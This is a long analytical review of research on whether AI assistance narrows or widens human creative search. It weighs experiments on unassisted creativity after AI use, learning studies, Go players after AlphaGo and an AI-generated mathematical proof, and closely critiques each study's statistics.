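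How developers train and update models also matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI that learns from people's beliefs while people learn from it. If the AI updated too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improved what people learned, but slower updating made improvement possible. Separate systems for particular places or topics helped in every case they considered, and replacing them with one global system made people worse informed about at least one thing.

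People can also break the loop by noticing that an answer is wrong. In a related puzzle that anthropologists call Rogers' paradox, copying takes less effort than finding things out, but copied knowledge goes out of date, so a society full of copiers may end up no better off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model in which AI doesn't remove the paradox, but people escape it if they can override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. This works well for a bus timetable, because people notice the error when the bus doesn't come, but less well for a plot or a café name, because a writer may never find out that hundreds of others received the same one.

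Knowledge could also collapse even if AI answers were not alike. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people who work things out for themselves also add to shared general knowledge. Very accurate personal advice from AI can make that effort seem pointless, and if people cut back enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

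*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this result depends heavily on how readily people reduce their effort, which the model assumes rather than measures. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge itself, which is becoming hard to defend. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the model's assumptions that everyone in a generation makes the same choice and that generations don't overlap. In a real society, some people keep putting effort into learning because they enjoy it, and older people can teach what they know to the young.

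## What people can do once the AI is taken away

The arguments about knowledge collapse depend on the assumption that people who get answers from AI put less effort into working things out themselves. If so, they might also get worse at creative work. Researchers can detect this decline only by taking the AI away and setting another task.

Few experiments test people after the AI is taken away. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer could use only a subset of the studies in their meta-analysis to look for carry-over effects.

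### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose two groups of people each score 50 on a creativity test. One group spends a month doing creative work with AI while the other does the same work without it. Everyone then takes a similar test without AI. These made-up scores show four possible results.

| Outcome | AI group's later score | Comparison group's later score | Has the AI group lost ability? |
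|---|---|---|---|
| Return to baseline | 50 | 50 | No |
| Decline below baseline | 42 | 50 | Yes |
| Missed practice | 50 | 58 | No |
| Lasting similarity | 50 | 50 | No, but its members' ideas are more alike |

If people's creative performance returns to baseline once the AI is taken away, they have lost its help, but their own ability is unchanged.

Missed practice is a real loss, especially for students, because people would have improved by working alone, but it isn't a decline. In the table, AI users end up 8 points behind whether they got worse or merely failed to improve, so researchers who test people only at the end can't tell which happened. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes this point about people who use AI to check facts, and recommends adding a group that spends the time on something unrelated. If AI users did worse than this group,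 which had no practice, missed practice couldn't be the whole explanation.

A low score can also be temporary. People who are tired, bored or annoyed at losing the tool may do badly for ten minutes and be back to normal the next day.

Lasting similarity is a property of the group's work, and it doesn't mean that anyone in the group has become less capable. Pupils of the same drawing teacher may all draw better than they used to and still draw alike.

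### Answers, guidance and a test alone

Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments that tested both standard kinds of creative thinking after the AI was taken away. In one, 460 people listed creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a bottle, with two minutes for each. Some saw uses suggested by GPT-4o, others saw its strategies for finding uses, and the rest had no help. The strategies came from SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist (substitute, combine, adapt, modify, put to another use, eliminate, reverse). Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

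In the other experiment, 640 people tried three problems from the Remote Associates Test. Some saw GPT-4o's answer. Others saw words associated with each of a problem's three clue words, along with encouragement to find the link themselves, and the rest saw neither. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone tried two more problems without AI.

| Unassisted result, compared with people who never had AI | After direct answers | After guidance |
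|---|---|---|
| Originality of uses | No clear difference (p = 1.000) | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Variety within a person's list | No clear difference (p = 0.747) | Lower (p = 0.017) |
| Number of uses | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Accuracy on word problems | No clear difference (p = 0.682) | 10.6 points lower (p = 0.005) |

People who had seen finished ideas or answers did about as well alone as people who had never had AI. Guidance, the kind of help that is supposed to keep people thinking, lowered the scores of those who had received it.

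The p-value of 1.000 that Kumar and colleagues reported does not prove that direct answers had no effect on originality. They made three comparisons between groups and corrected for this by multiplying each p-value by three, with a maximum of 1, so the uncorrected value could have been anything from about 0.33 upwards. They also planned the experiment to have only a 70% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it could easily have missed a small one.

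The result for word problems is similarly uncertain. If the groups were about the same size, the published p-values imply that people who had seen answers scored about 3 points lower than people who had worked alone. The plausible range runs from roughly 11 points lower to 5 points higher.

For guidance, the range runs from 18.6 points lower to 2.7 points lower. Each person attempted two problems, so a gap of 10.6 points means about one fewer correct answer for every five people. Judging by the statistics, Kumar and colleagues appear to have counted each person's two attempts as if they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. This probably isn't a serious problem, because the gap would remain significant even if the two attempts were correlated at 0.5.

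Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that AI help "may inadvertently hinder independent creative performance". They don't separate answers from guidance there, so a reader could easily conclude that both did harm. They also mention short-term boosts in creativity while people had the AI. Direct answers did help with the word problems, but neither ideas nor strategies made the uses people thought of for objects more original.

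This may be partly because people didn't rely much on GPT-4o's ideas. They saw seven per object and submitted about five ideas, some of them their own. GPT-4o's ideas scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ones people submitted. Few participants seem to have copied everything, which limits what the experiment can show about people who do.

### Why guidance might have lowered scores

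Missed practice doesn't explain the pattern well. If it were the main problem, people who were shown the answers to word problems should have done worst. They had the least practice because they could type in an answer without thinking, while people who got guidance still had to find it.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the amount of reading may have mattered. The guidance for word problems was much longer than a one-word answer, and people who saw strategies for using objects listed fewer uses while the strategies were available. They may have been tired by the final round, and playing Snake for a minute would have given them little rest. But all three groups listed similar numbers of uses in that round, and we would expect an exhausted group to list fewer.

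People may also have kept using a method that didn't suit them. Someone who has just seen lists of words associated with each clue may try to make such lists in their head, and find this harder than waiting for the answer to occur to them. Likewise, someone who has applied "combine" and "reverse" to a shoe may apply them to a bottle and get similar results. The uses people listed after seeing strategies tended to be more similar to their own earlier ones, although this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

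Confidence may also have played a part. People in every group rated their own creativity lower after the word problems than before, but the drop was more than twice as large after guidance as after no help. They also found the final problems harder.

None of these explanations requires anyone to have lost an ability. Participants took no unassisted creativity test before the AI rounds, so the experiments can't show that their unassisted creativity declined. A second test the next day would have helped show whether the effect was more than tiredness or a bad choice of method.

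Kumar and colleagues also note that real users spend far longer with AI, and suspect that longer use would have larger effects. That could happen, but longer use could also help. Three two-minute rounds are hardly enough to learn a brainstorming technique like SCAMPER, and someone who used it for months might become good at it. The results do show that withholding the answer isn't enough to make a tool good for people's own thinking.

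### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for 30 days. On the first day, everyone worked without AI. For the next five days, 31 of the students used ChatGPT while the other 30 continued without it. Everyone worked without AI again on day 7, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge.

On each day of the first week, the students spent three minutes listing uses for an object, then took as long as they liked to invent new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Raters who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT scored the ideas.

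On day 6, the lists of uses written by students with ChatGPT had an average novelty score of 39.8, compared with 14.8 for students working alone. This score adds up the ratings of all a student's ideas, so longer lists tend to score higher. A day later, without ChatGPT, the first group had lost most of its advantage.

| Unassisted uses on day 7 | Always worked alone | Previously used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
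| Novelty | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| Usefulness | 27.3 | 26.7 |
| Number of categories | 5.8 | 5.7 |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a return to baseline, meaning that the two groups were level again. The raw scores can't show whether students returned to their own starting point, because some objects were much easier than others. Students who never used ChatGPT went from 7.5 for novelty on day 1 to 30.8 on day 2, an implausibly large rise for a one-day change in creativity.

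There is no sign of a decline here either. The plausible range for novelty on day 7 runs from almost no difference to about 9 points in favour of the former ChatGPT users. The other measures are less precise. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest loss or gain.

Liu and colleagues write that the groups didn't differ significantly on any measure of creativity after ChatGPT was taken away. But a table of test results in their paper gives p = 0.021 for the usefulness of the product ideas on day 7, and p = 0.038 for the novelty of the sponge uses on day 30. The former ChatGPT users scored higher on both.

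Two tables give different figures for the day 30 difference in novelty between former ChatGPT users and students who worked alone. The average scores in one table are 2.56 and 2.40, a difference of 0.16, but the difference in the table of test results is 3.69. The most likely explanation is that the smaller numbers are averages per idea and the larger one compares totals. Former ChatGPT users covered 5.39 categories on average and the other students 4.27. If each category stands for roughly one idea, multiplying these counts by the average scores gives totals of 13.8 and 10.2, which differ by about 3.6. The same calculation for usefulness gives a difference of 5.9, close to the 6.26 in the table.

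If this is right, former ChatGPT users thought of about one more use for a sponge than everyone else, and their ideas were about as novel. That isn't strong evidence of a benefit, because the table contains 11 comparisons from after ChatGPT was taken away, and chance alone would often make at least one significant. But the results are hard to read as a loss of creativity, although Pulse Nigeria covered the experiment under the headline *Study ChatGPT use may harm creativity* (2026).

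### Did the students' ideas stay alike?

More worryingly, Liu and colleagues found that the former ChatGPT users' ideas remained more similar to each other, as measured by embedding similarity.

| Similarity of uses for objects | Always worked alone | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, with ChatGPT (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
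| Day 30, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap on day 30 was a little under half the average gap while the students had ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues call this gap highly significant (p ≤ 0.001) but don't say whether their test compared students, pairs of students or pairs of ideas. Treating pairs as independent would overstate the certainty here too, since the two groups contain 900 pairs but only 61 students.

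A made-up calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose similarity scores for pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15. If all 900 pairs were independent, a gap of 0.06 would be about six times its standard error, which is very strong evidence. If 30% of the variance came from some students having more typical ideas than others, the same gap would be only about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth without the students' individual answers.

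The gap also grew from 0.03 to 0.06 after day 7, though it should have shrunk if ChatGPT had left an impression that slowly wore off. The change of object may explain this, since ideas for a sponge may overlap more than ideas for the object used on day 7. If so, the month-long effect depends on how 61 people answered a question about one object.

Liu and colleagues checked their result by counting the strings of characters that students' answers had in common. On day 30, former ChatGPT users shared 61% more of these strings than the other students. This could be because the former ChatGPT users wrote longer lists. If the comparison used whole lists, and each of theirs was 26% longer, as the category counts suggest, chance matches between two lists would rise by about 59% (1.26 × 1.26 ≈ 1.59). Longer lists can't explain the difference on day 7, when both groups covered about the same number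 of categories but the former ChatGPT users still shared 36% more strings.

In a third analysis, the researchers flattened the embeddings into a two-dimensional map and measured the area that each group's ideas covered. On day 7, both groups covered 0.22. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users covered 0.15 and the others 0.23. Liu and colleagues conclude that the narrowing continued on both days, but this measure supports that conclusion only on day 30 for ideas about the uses of objects.

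Lasting similarity is still plausible. Students who spent five days reading ChatGPT's suggestions may have remembered the kinds of uses it tends to offer. That would make their lists slightly longer and slightly more alike, which fits the day 30 results quite well. Kumar and colleagues found signs of lasting similarity after strategies but not after direct answers, though participants given direct answers had seen only three short lists. Five days of conversation could have a more lasting effect than six minutes of reading, and a larger experiment with several objects on the final day could test that.

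### The "creative scar"

The same research group later made a much stronger version of the claim, using the term "creative scar" for what AI leaves behind. Ghauri (2026), in *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop*, reports that the researchers analysed 419,000 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Authors who used AI published more, and in higher-ranked journals. Ghauri writes that when the researchers removed the AI, creativity fell below its starting level.

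Researchers studying 419,000 published papers cannot take AI away from the people who wrote them. At most, they can see what happened to authors who seem to have stopped using it. Those authors may have stopped because they changed subject, ran out of funding or took on more teaching, any of which could also affect their next paper. The number of papers someone publishes and the rank of the journals are also poor measures of creativity, because they depend on co-authors, referees and how much time a person has to write.

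In the Peking University group's 2024 experiment, people who lost access to AI did no worse than the comparison group. So the laboratory evidence supports at most a lasting similarity between people's ideas, not a loss of ability.

Ghauri also mentions a separate experiment in which readers enjoyed AI-assisted writing more, but the ideas stayed alike after the AI was gone. This seems to combine two studies. Doshi and Hauser's readers did enjoy the AI-assisted stories more, but none of the writers went on to write a story without AI. The lasting similarity sounds like the result from the 61 students. Unless the "creative scar" paper includes laboratory data from different students, it reports the same finding again and shouldn't count as a replication.

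### What happens when people are learning

Experiments on learning have found clearer harm. In a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI performs, what remains?* that students in this experiment with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than students without it, but grades 17% lower than those students on an exam without AI. A version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this loss. Guidance therefore did better than direct answers here, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found.

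Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar drawback among 52 software developers who were learning to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

These students and developers were learning something new, so they had little ability to lose. Instead, they missed practice and learned less than they would have by working alone. Riva and colleagues discuss the term "never-skilling" for this, as distinct from "deskilling", the loss of a skill one already has. The distinction matters for creativity because most adults can already think of uses for a shoe. A creativity test given to adults after a few days of AI use therefore mainly measures deskilling, and the mathematics and programming results are only weak evidence that deskilling occurs.

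A loss of motivation can also lower scores. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers removed it without warning for the last three. Riva and colleagues report that across the paper's experiments, which also covered reading tasks, people who had lost the AI solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. They may well have resented having to work by hand, since they had used the AI for only about ten minutes and are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in that time.

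Creative tasks could suffer in the same way, since coming up with a sixth use for a bottle takes some persistence. But in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who had lost the AI still listed as many uses as the others.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found gains instead. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some could use any AI tool they liked. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

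The students also wrote a second essay in that later session, on the same topic but with a different question and no AI or notes. Those who'd had access to AI earlier scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. Writing an essay is closer to creative work than taking a multiple-choice test, but the graders were looking for accuracy, evidence and clear writing, so an essay could score well without any surprising ideas.

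The fixed time limit may be part of the explanation. Students with AI studied for as long as those without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, and many asked ChatGPT to explain things. When people can finish early, AI may also lead them to stop sooner.

Contractor and Reyes also found that the gains faded among students who had AI write for them, but this finding is based on very few people. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and only 9% of those users had it write for them. If half of the 211 students were allowed to use AI, that is about seven people. They also chose to use AI this way, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

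Whether people miss out on learning therefore seems to depend on how they use the AI and the time it saves. None of these experiments measured how widely people search for ideas.

### The idea of creative atrophy

Some researchers suspect that the main harm takes longer to appear. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) propose that people who rely on AI for a long time may become worse at thinking of ideas and less confident in their creativity. They compare this to earlier research on people who remember less because they can search Google, or navigate less well because they use GPS. The paper sets out ways to define and measure such a loss but doesn't report an experiment that found one.

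*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also reports that theoretical models predict a gradual wasting of creativity. The studies it covers link uncritical AI use to less original work, but also link AI to more ideas and greater creative confidence, depending on how people use it.

The best reason to take the hypothesis seriously is that skilled people sometimes get worse at tasks they hand over to machines. Trattner mentions research finding that airline pilots' flying skills deteriorate when rarely practised, especially mental skills such as navigation. In a study of colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This looks like deskilling, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning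 anyone, so something else may have changed in between. The study also involved a system that spots growths on a screen rather than one that generates text or ideas.

Creativity may be harder to lose than the ability to navigate. A driver who always follows satellite directions has almost no other occasion to plan a route, but someone who asks a chatbot for café names still has to think of a meal to make from leftovers or an excuse for leaving a party. If divergent thinking draws on a general ability to search memory, ordinary life gives people plenty of practice. The more specialised parts of creative work are probably at greater risk. An author who has a chatbot plot every novel for five years may still make up good jokes at dinner but forget how to resolve a difficult point in a plot.

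A laboratory study lasting a few days can't show whether prolonged AI use weakens people's own creative skills. Researchers would need to measure what working writers or designers can do without AI, then randomly assign some to use it and others to work just as often without it, and follow both groups for months. Otherwise, an author who got worse at plotting might only be out of practice.

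## The case that AI answers widen creative search

AI answers can widen people's creative search. A café owner who can think only of coffee puns for a name may get little from another hour of trying, but a chatbot can offer her names from astronomy or the history of her street. People with few ideas of their own have the most to gain, because more of what the AI suggests is new to them. People who get a usable idea quickly also have more time to develop it.

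Supporters of this view can add that people searching on their own usually start with common ideas, so even an ordinary suggestion may take them further than they would otherwise go.

### Better work on average

The broadest evidence that AI helps individuals comes from *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 141 effects from 44 studies that compared people doing a creative task with AI to people doing it alone. People with AI did better by an average of g = 0.54. If scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of them did better than the average person working alone.

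The plausible range for this average is 0.27 to 0.81, and the estimate from Holzner and colleagues, 0.27, is at the bottom of it. The meta-analysis also showed signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The researchers checked how robust their result was with several statistical methods, but these can only estimate what the missing studies would have shown. The true average may well be closer to 0.27 than to 0.54.

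AI helped non-experts more than experts, and helped more with general creative tasks than with specialised ones. In Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment, the least creative writers likewise gained the most. A professional copywriter has probably already thought of the first ten slogans a chatbot suggests, but someone writing their first advertisement may not have thought of any.

AI can help people find better ideas even if its own are no better than theirs, because it gives them more to choose from. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* pooled 115 effects from 17 experiments published up to January 2025 and found no significant difference in creativity between ideas from people and ideas from AI. Suppose a person thinks of one idea and the AI supplies another, unrelated idea of the same average quality. If the person always picks the better one, the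 chosen idea will be, on average, 0.56 standard deviations better than what either source gives alone. That is about as large as the gain in the meta-analysis, although people sometimes pick the worse idea. A second idea from a colleague would help just as much, but colleagues aren't always available.

There is less evidence that people use the time they save to develop their ideas. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study spent it on reading and searching, but using the image generator in the avatar experiment took time away from drawing.

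### Adding AI ideas to a group's own

In the short-story experiment, individual work improved but the group's work became less varied. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who saw many AI ideas came up with more varied ideas as a group, though their ideas were no more creative.

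The 844 participants were volunteers, mostly Reddit users and readers of a newsletter for creative professionals. They submitted 3,414 uses for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle. For each object, they saw six example uses, ranked them by creativity and submitted one use of their own. In the comparison condition, people had written all six examples. ChatGPT had written two in the light-exposure condition and more in the heavy-exposure condition. The researchers labelled the AI ideas for some participants but not for others.

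The human examples were always the latest ideas from earlier participants in the same condition, so each person's idea could influence those later in the chain, roughly as in a brainstorming group. The researchers restarted each chain after about 20 people and ran seven chains for every combination of object and condition.

With heavy exposure to AI ideas, the median cosine distance between people's ideas was larger by 0.012 when the AI ideas were labeled and by 0.008 when they weren't. These differences are small, about the same size as the narrowing in the short-story experiment, where similarity rose by a little under 0.01, although the two experiments used somewhat different measures.

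The reported p-values of 0.001 also make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers repeatedly drew 50 ideas at random from a pool of about 100 for each object and condition, and their test appears to treat these overlapping samples as separate evidence. In one of the paper's tables, the same test shows that light exposure significantly increased variety when the AI ideas were labelled and significantly reduced it when they weren't. The main text instead reports the increase for unlabelled ideas. Labels are unlikely to reverse the effect of the same ideas, so at least one of these results is probably due to chance.

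Seeing AI ideas didn't make people's own ideas more original (p = 0.97), even though ChatGPT's ideas scored 0.62 points higher than typical human ones on a five-point scale. But the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since the plausible effect of heavy exposure without labels ranges from a decrease of about 0.17 points to an increase of about 0.27.

In chains where people saw only other people's ideas, the distance between ideas fell by about 0.004 with each new person, or 0.05 from the seventh person to the twentieth. The distance stayed roughly level in chains with heavy exposure to AI ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people were converging on each other's ideas and that the AI ideas interrupted this.

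Their measure doesn't fit that explanation perfectly. It compares ideas at the same position in separate chains, and people in one chain never saw ideas from another. If each chain had settled on its own theme, the chains could have become less alike. Perhaps every chain gradually lost its stranger ideas and settled on the same common ones, while the AI kept reintroducing less common ones.

Several differences in design could explain why this experiment found more variety and the short-story experiment found less.

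| | Short stories | Uses for objects |
|---|---|---|
| What the comparison group saw | No examples | Six ideas from other people |
| How people got AI ideas | By clicking a button | Mixed in with human ideas |
| What each person wrote | An eight-sentence story | One short use |
| Group diversity with AI | Lower | Higher with heavy exposure |

The comparison group is probably the most important difference. Doshi and Hauser compared AI with working alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared it with reading other people's ideas, which can itself cause fixation. AI might therefore narrow the ideas of people who would otherwise work alone and widen those of people who would otherwise brainstorm together. A group that saw no examples would have helped test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

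Ashkinaze and colleagues stress that their participants saw AI ideas but didn't ask for them. When people do ask ChatGPT for help, their ideas usually become less varied. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that this happened in 37 of the 45 comparisons that Meincke and colleagues made. A person who asks for an idea may accept the first good one, whereas someone who has just ranked six examples has seen several alternatives.

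### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from the board game Go covers a much longer period. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses it as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

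In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how people's play changed afterwards by analysing more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. To judge quality, they used a program called KataGo to calculate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. They measured novelty by how early each game's sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in the records, so a game that first differed at move 8 counted as more novel than one that first differed at move 12.

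The quality of play had hardly changed for 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before 2016, a novel move reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than a familiar one, after allowing for who was playing and how far the game had gone. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11.

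Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded those moves. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where almost every position is new and memorised sequences are of little use, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the earlier records, so that copying one of those sequences would no longer count as novel.

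Professionals study with AI but have to play without it, so these results concern unassisted performance. They suggest that AI answers can leave people better at searching alone. The comparison over time can't prove that AI was the cause, but a natural experiment supports that explanation. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This difference supports an effect on the quality of play, though not necessarily on its novelty.

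Go players can become more alike even as they play moves no one has played before. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017. Players may have moved together from the old sequences towards the same new ones.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured group diversity more directly, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He counted the "effective number" of openings, where an opening is the first two moves:

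effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. Four equally popular openings give an effective number of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of games and the others for 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. Across all the games, players used 256 openings, but the effective number was about 11.

This number reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately once superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed quickly around 2018 but soon returned to its earlier pace of change, and no new families of openings appeared. Beheim also found that the moves that followed one popular pair of first moves became less varied. So AI doesn't seem to have made Go players more uniform overall, but the lasting gain in variety was modest, at least in the opening moves.

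Go programs also differ from chatbots in ways that favour exploration. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself rather than by studying human games, so it didn't inherit people's habits. Players can use a program to see how a strange move affects their chances of winning. A chatbot can suggest a strange café name, but the owner can't easily find out how many customers it would attract.

### The Unique Games proof

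Mathematics also has a clear test of success. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those of a standard method, so probably no fast method can do it. The proof comes with a certificate that a computer can check.

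*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years and is married to Aaronson. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", whose recursive construction she called "alien craziness". Codes are ways of representing information, and this one was neither of the two she named as familiar. She still thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code.

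This answer is hardly generic, and some of the other results were also unexpected. Aaronson writes that one, about quantum computing, is the opposite of what most specialists expected, and that another is a method for multiplying large tables of numbers that works completely differently from earlier ones.

But an original answer doesn't make people's ideas more varied if they all receive the same one. Everyone who downloads the proof gets the same strange code, which could still fix a whole field on one approach. Models can also be original on a hard problem and repetitive on an easy one, such as naming a tree in Parikh's census. This may be partly because proofs can be checked. A system can make many attempts at a proof and keep one that works, however odd it looks. There is no such test for a café name, so the user usually gets one that already had a high probability in the model.

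The proof will widen people's search only if they can learn from it. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but she expects mathematicians to learn a lot from it. She also imagines a future where people with vision supply ideas and AI helps check them and carry them out, freeing time for the creative part of the work. Competition from AI can also rush people. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

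### When a better average makes up for less variety

Often only the best idea matters. A publisher who receives 100 outlines may want just one. If AI improves the average outline but makes the outlines more alike, the best one could be better or worse than before.

A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the quality of idea i is

Qᵢ = μ + σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ)

where μ is the average quality and σ is the standard deviation. Z is luck that all the ideas share, and εᵢ is luck that affects only idea i. Each is an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the qualities of any two ideas is then ρ.

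If all 100 outlines are for vampire novels, for example, Z might be how much readers want vampire novels that year. It raises or lowers every outline together, so it can't make one stand out, and over many years it averages zero. Only the individual part helps to produce a winner, which gives

expected best = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × eₙ

where eₙ is the expected largest value among n independent draws. For 100 ideas, it is about 2.51. If the ideas' qualities are unrelated, the best one is therefore expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the average. If they correlate at 0.3, this falls to √0.7 × 2.51 ≈ 2.10. The average has to rise by 0.41 standard deviations to make up the difference.

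| Number of ideas | eₙ | Rise in the average needed if ρ goes from 0 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.53 |

A lack of variety doesn't matter to someone who will use the first idea they get, but it matters a lot to a competition with 1,000 entries. If AI raises average quality by 0.54 standard deviations, as in the larger meta-analysis, the best of 100 ideas improves even if the ideas have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. If the increase is only 0.27, as Holzner and colleagues estimate, the best idea is 0.14 standard deviations worse at the same correlation.

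People's ideas are never completely unrelated, even without AI. If their qualities already correlate at 0.2, a rise to 0.3 lowers the quality of the best of 100 ideas by only about 0.14 standard deviations. The publisher may also fail to recognise the best outline. If an editor's judgements of the individual part of quality correlate at only 0.5 with the truth, the loss of 0.41 in the table falls to about 0.2, because the editor would often have missed the best idea anyway.

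AI may also reduce the spread of quality, which is a more serious problem for the optimistic case. If it mainly helps weaker writers, the average rises because there are fewer bad ideas, while the best ideas hardly change. Suppose the average rises by 0.54 standard deviations but the standard deviation shrinks by a fifth. Even if the ideas are uncorrelated, the expected best of 100 is 0.54 + 0.8 × 2.51 ≈ 2.55 above the old average, barely higher than the original 2.51. With a correlation of 0.3 between ideas, it falls to 2.22. This is a realistic concern because Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI improved the best stories.

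Textual similarity is not a reliable substitute for ρ. Two stories with the same plot can have very similar embeddings even if one is moving and the other is dull, so their quality may be nearly unrelated. Two business plans with hardly any words in common can both fail because they depend on cheap electricity. Using 0.7, a typical cosine for two answers to the same request, as ρ would lower the best of 100 ideas from 2.51 to 1.37 standard deviations above the average, which could greatly exaggerate the loss. To estimate ρ, researchers would need to compare ideas across many tasks to see whether those from the same AI tend to succeed or fail together.

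## How incentives, skill and division of labour change the effect

AI may narrow people's work less when they have a good reason to be original, when they are skilled, or when they do the right part of the work themselves. Paid participants usually have little reason to stand out, so Jo and Raghavan promised some of their participants a bonus for originality.

### A bonus for being different

In the first of two experiments, 200 people spent up to five minutes planning a short story without AI, then had 20 minutes to write 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people had nine minutes to write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera with given features, such as a 5× zoom. Half the people in each experiment had a chat window with GPT-5 mini beside their text. They had to use it at least once but could ignore what it wrote.

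Jo and Raghavan also randomly assigned the rewards. The originality group competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original texts. In the quality group, anyone could earn a bonus by meeting a standard for technical quality, such as clear organisation. In the end everybody got the same small bonus, but nobody knew this while writing. Each combination of AI access and reward had 50 people in the story experiment and 100 in the pitch experiment.

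Each text's similarity score was its average similarity to the others in its group:

Yᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ S(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), adding up over every person j except i

Here Xᵢ is person i's text, S is the similarity between two texts, and n is the number of people with the same AI access and reward. The group's score is the average of its members' scores. To estimate the margin of error, Jo and Raghavan recalculated the group's score leaving out one person at a time, which avoids the problem that ordinary t-tests have with such scores.

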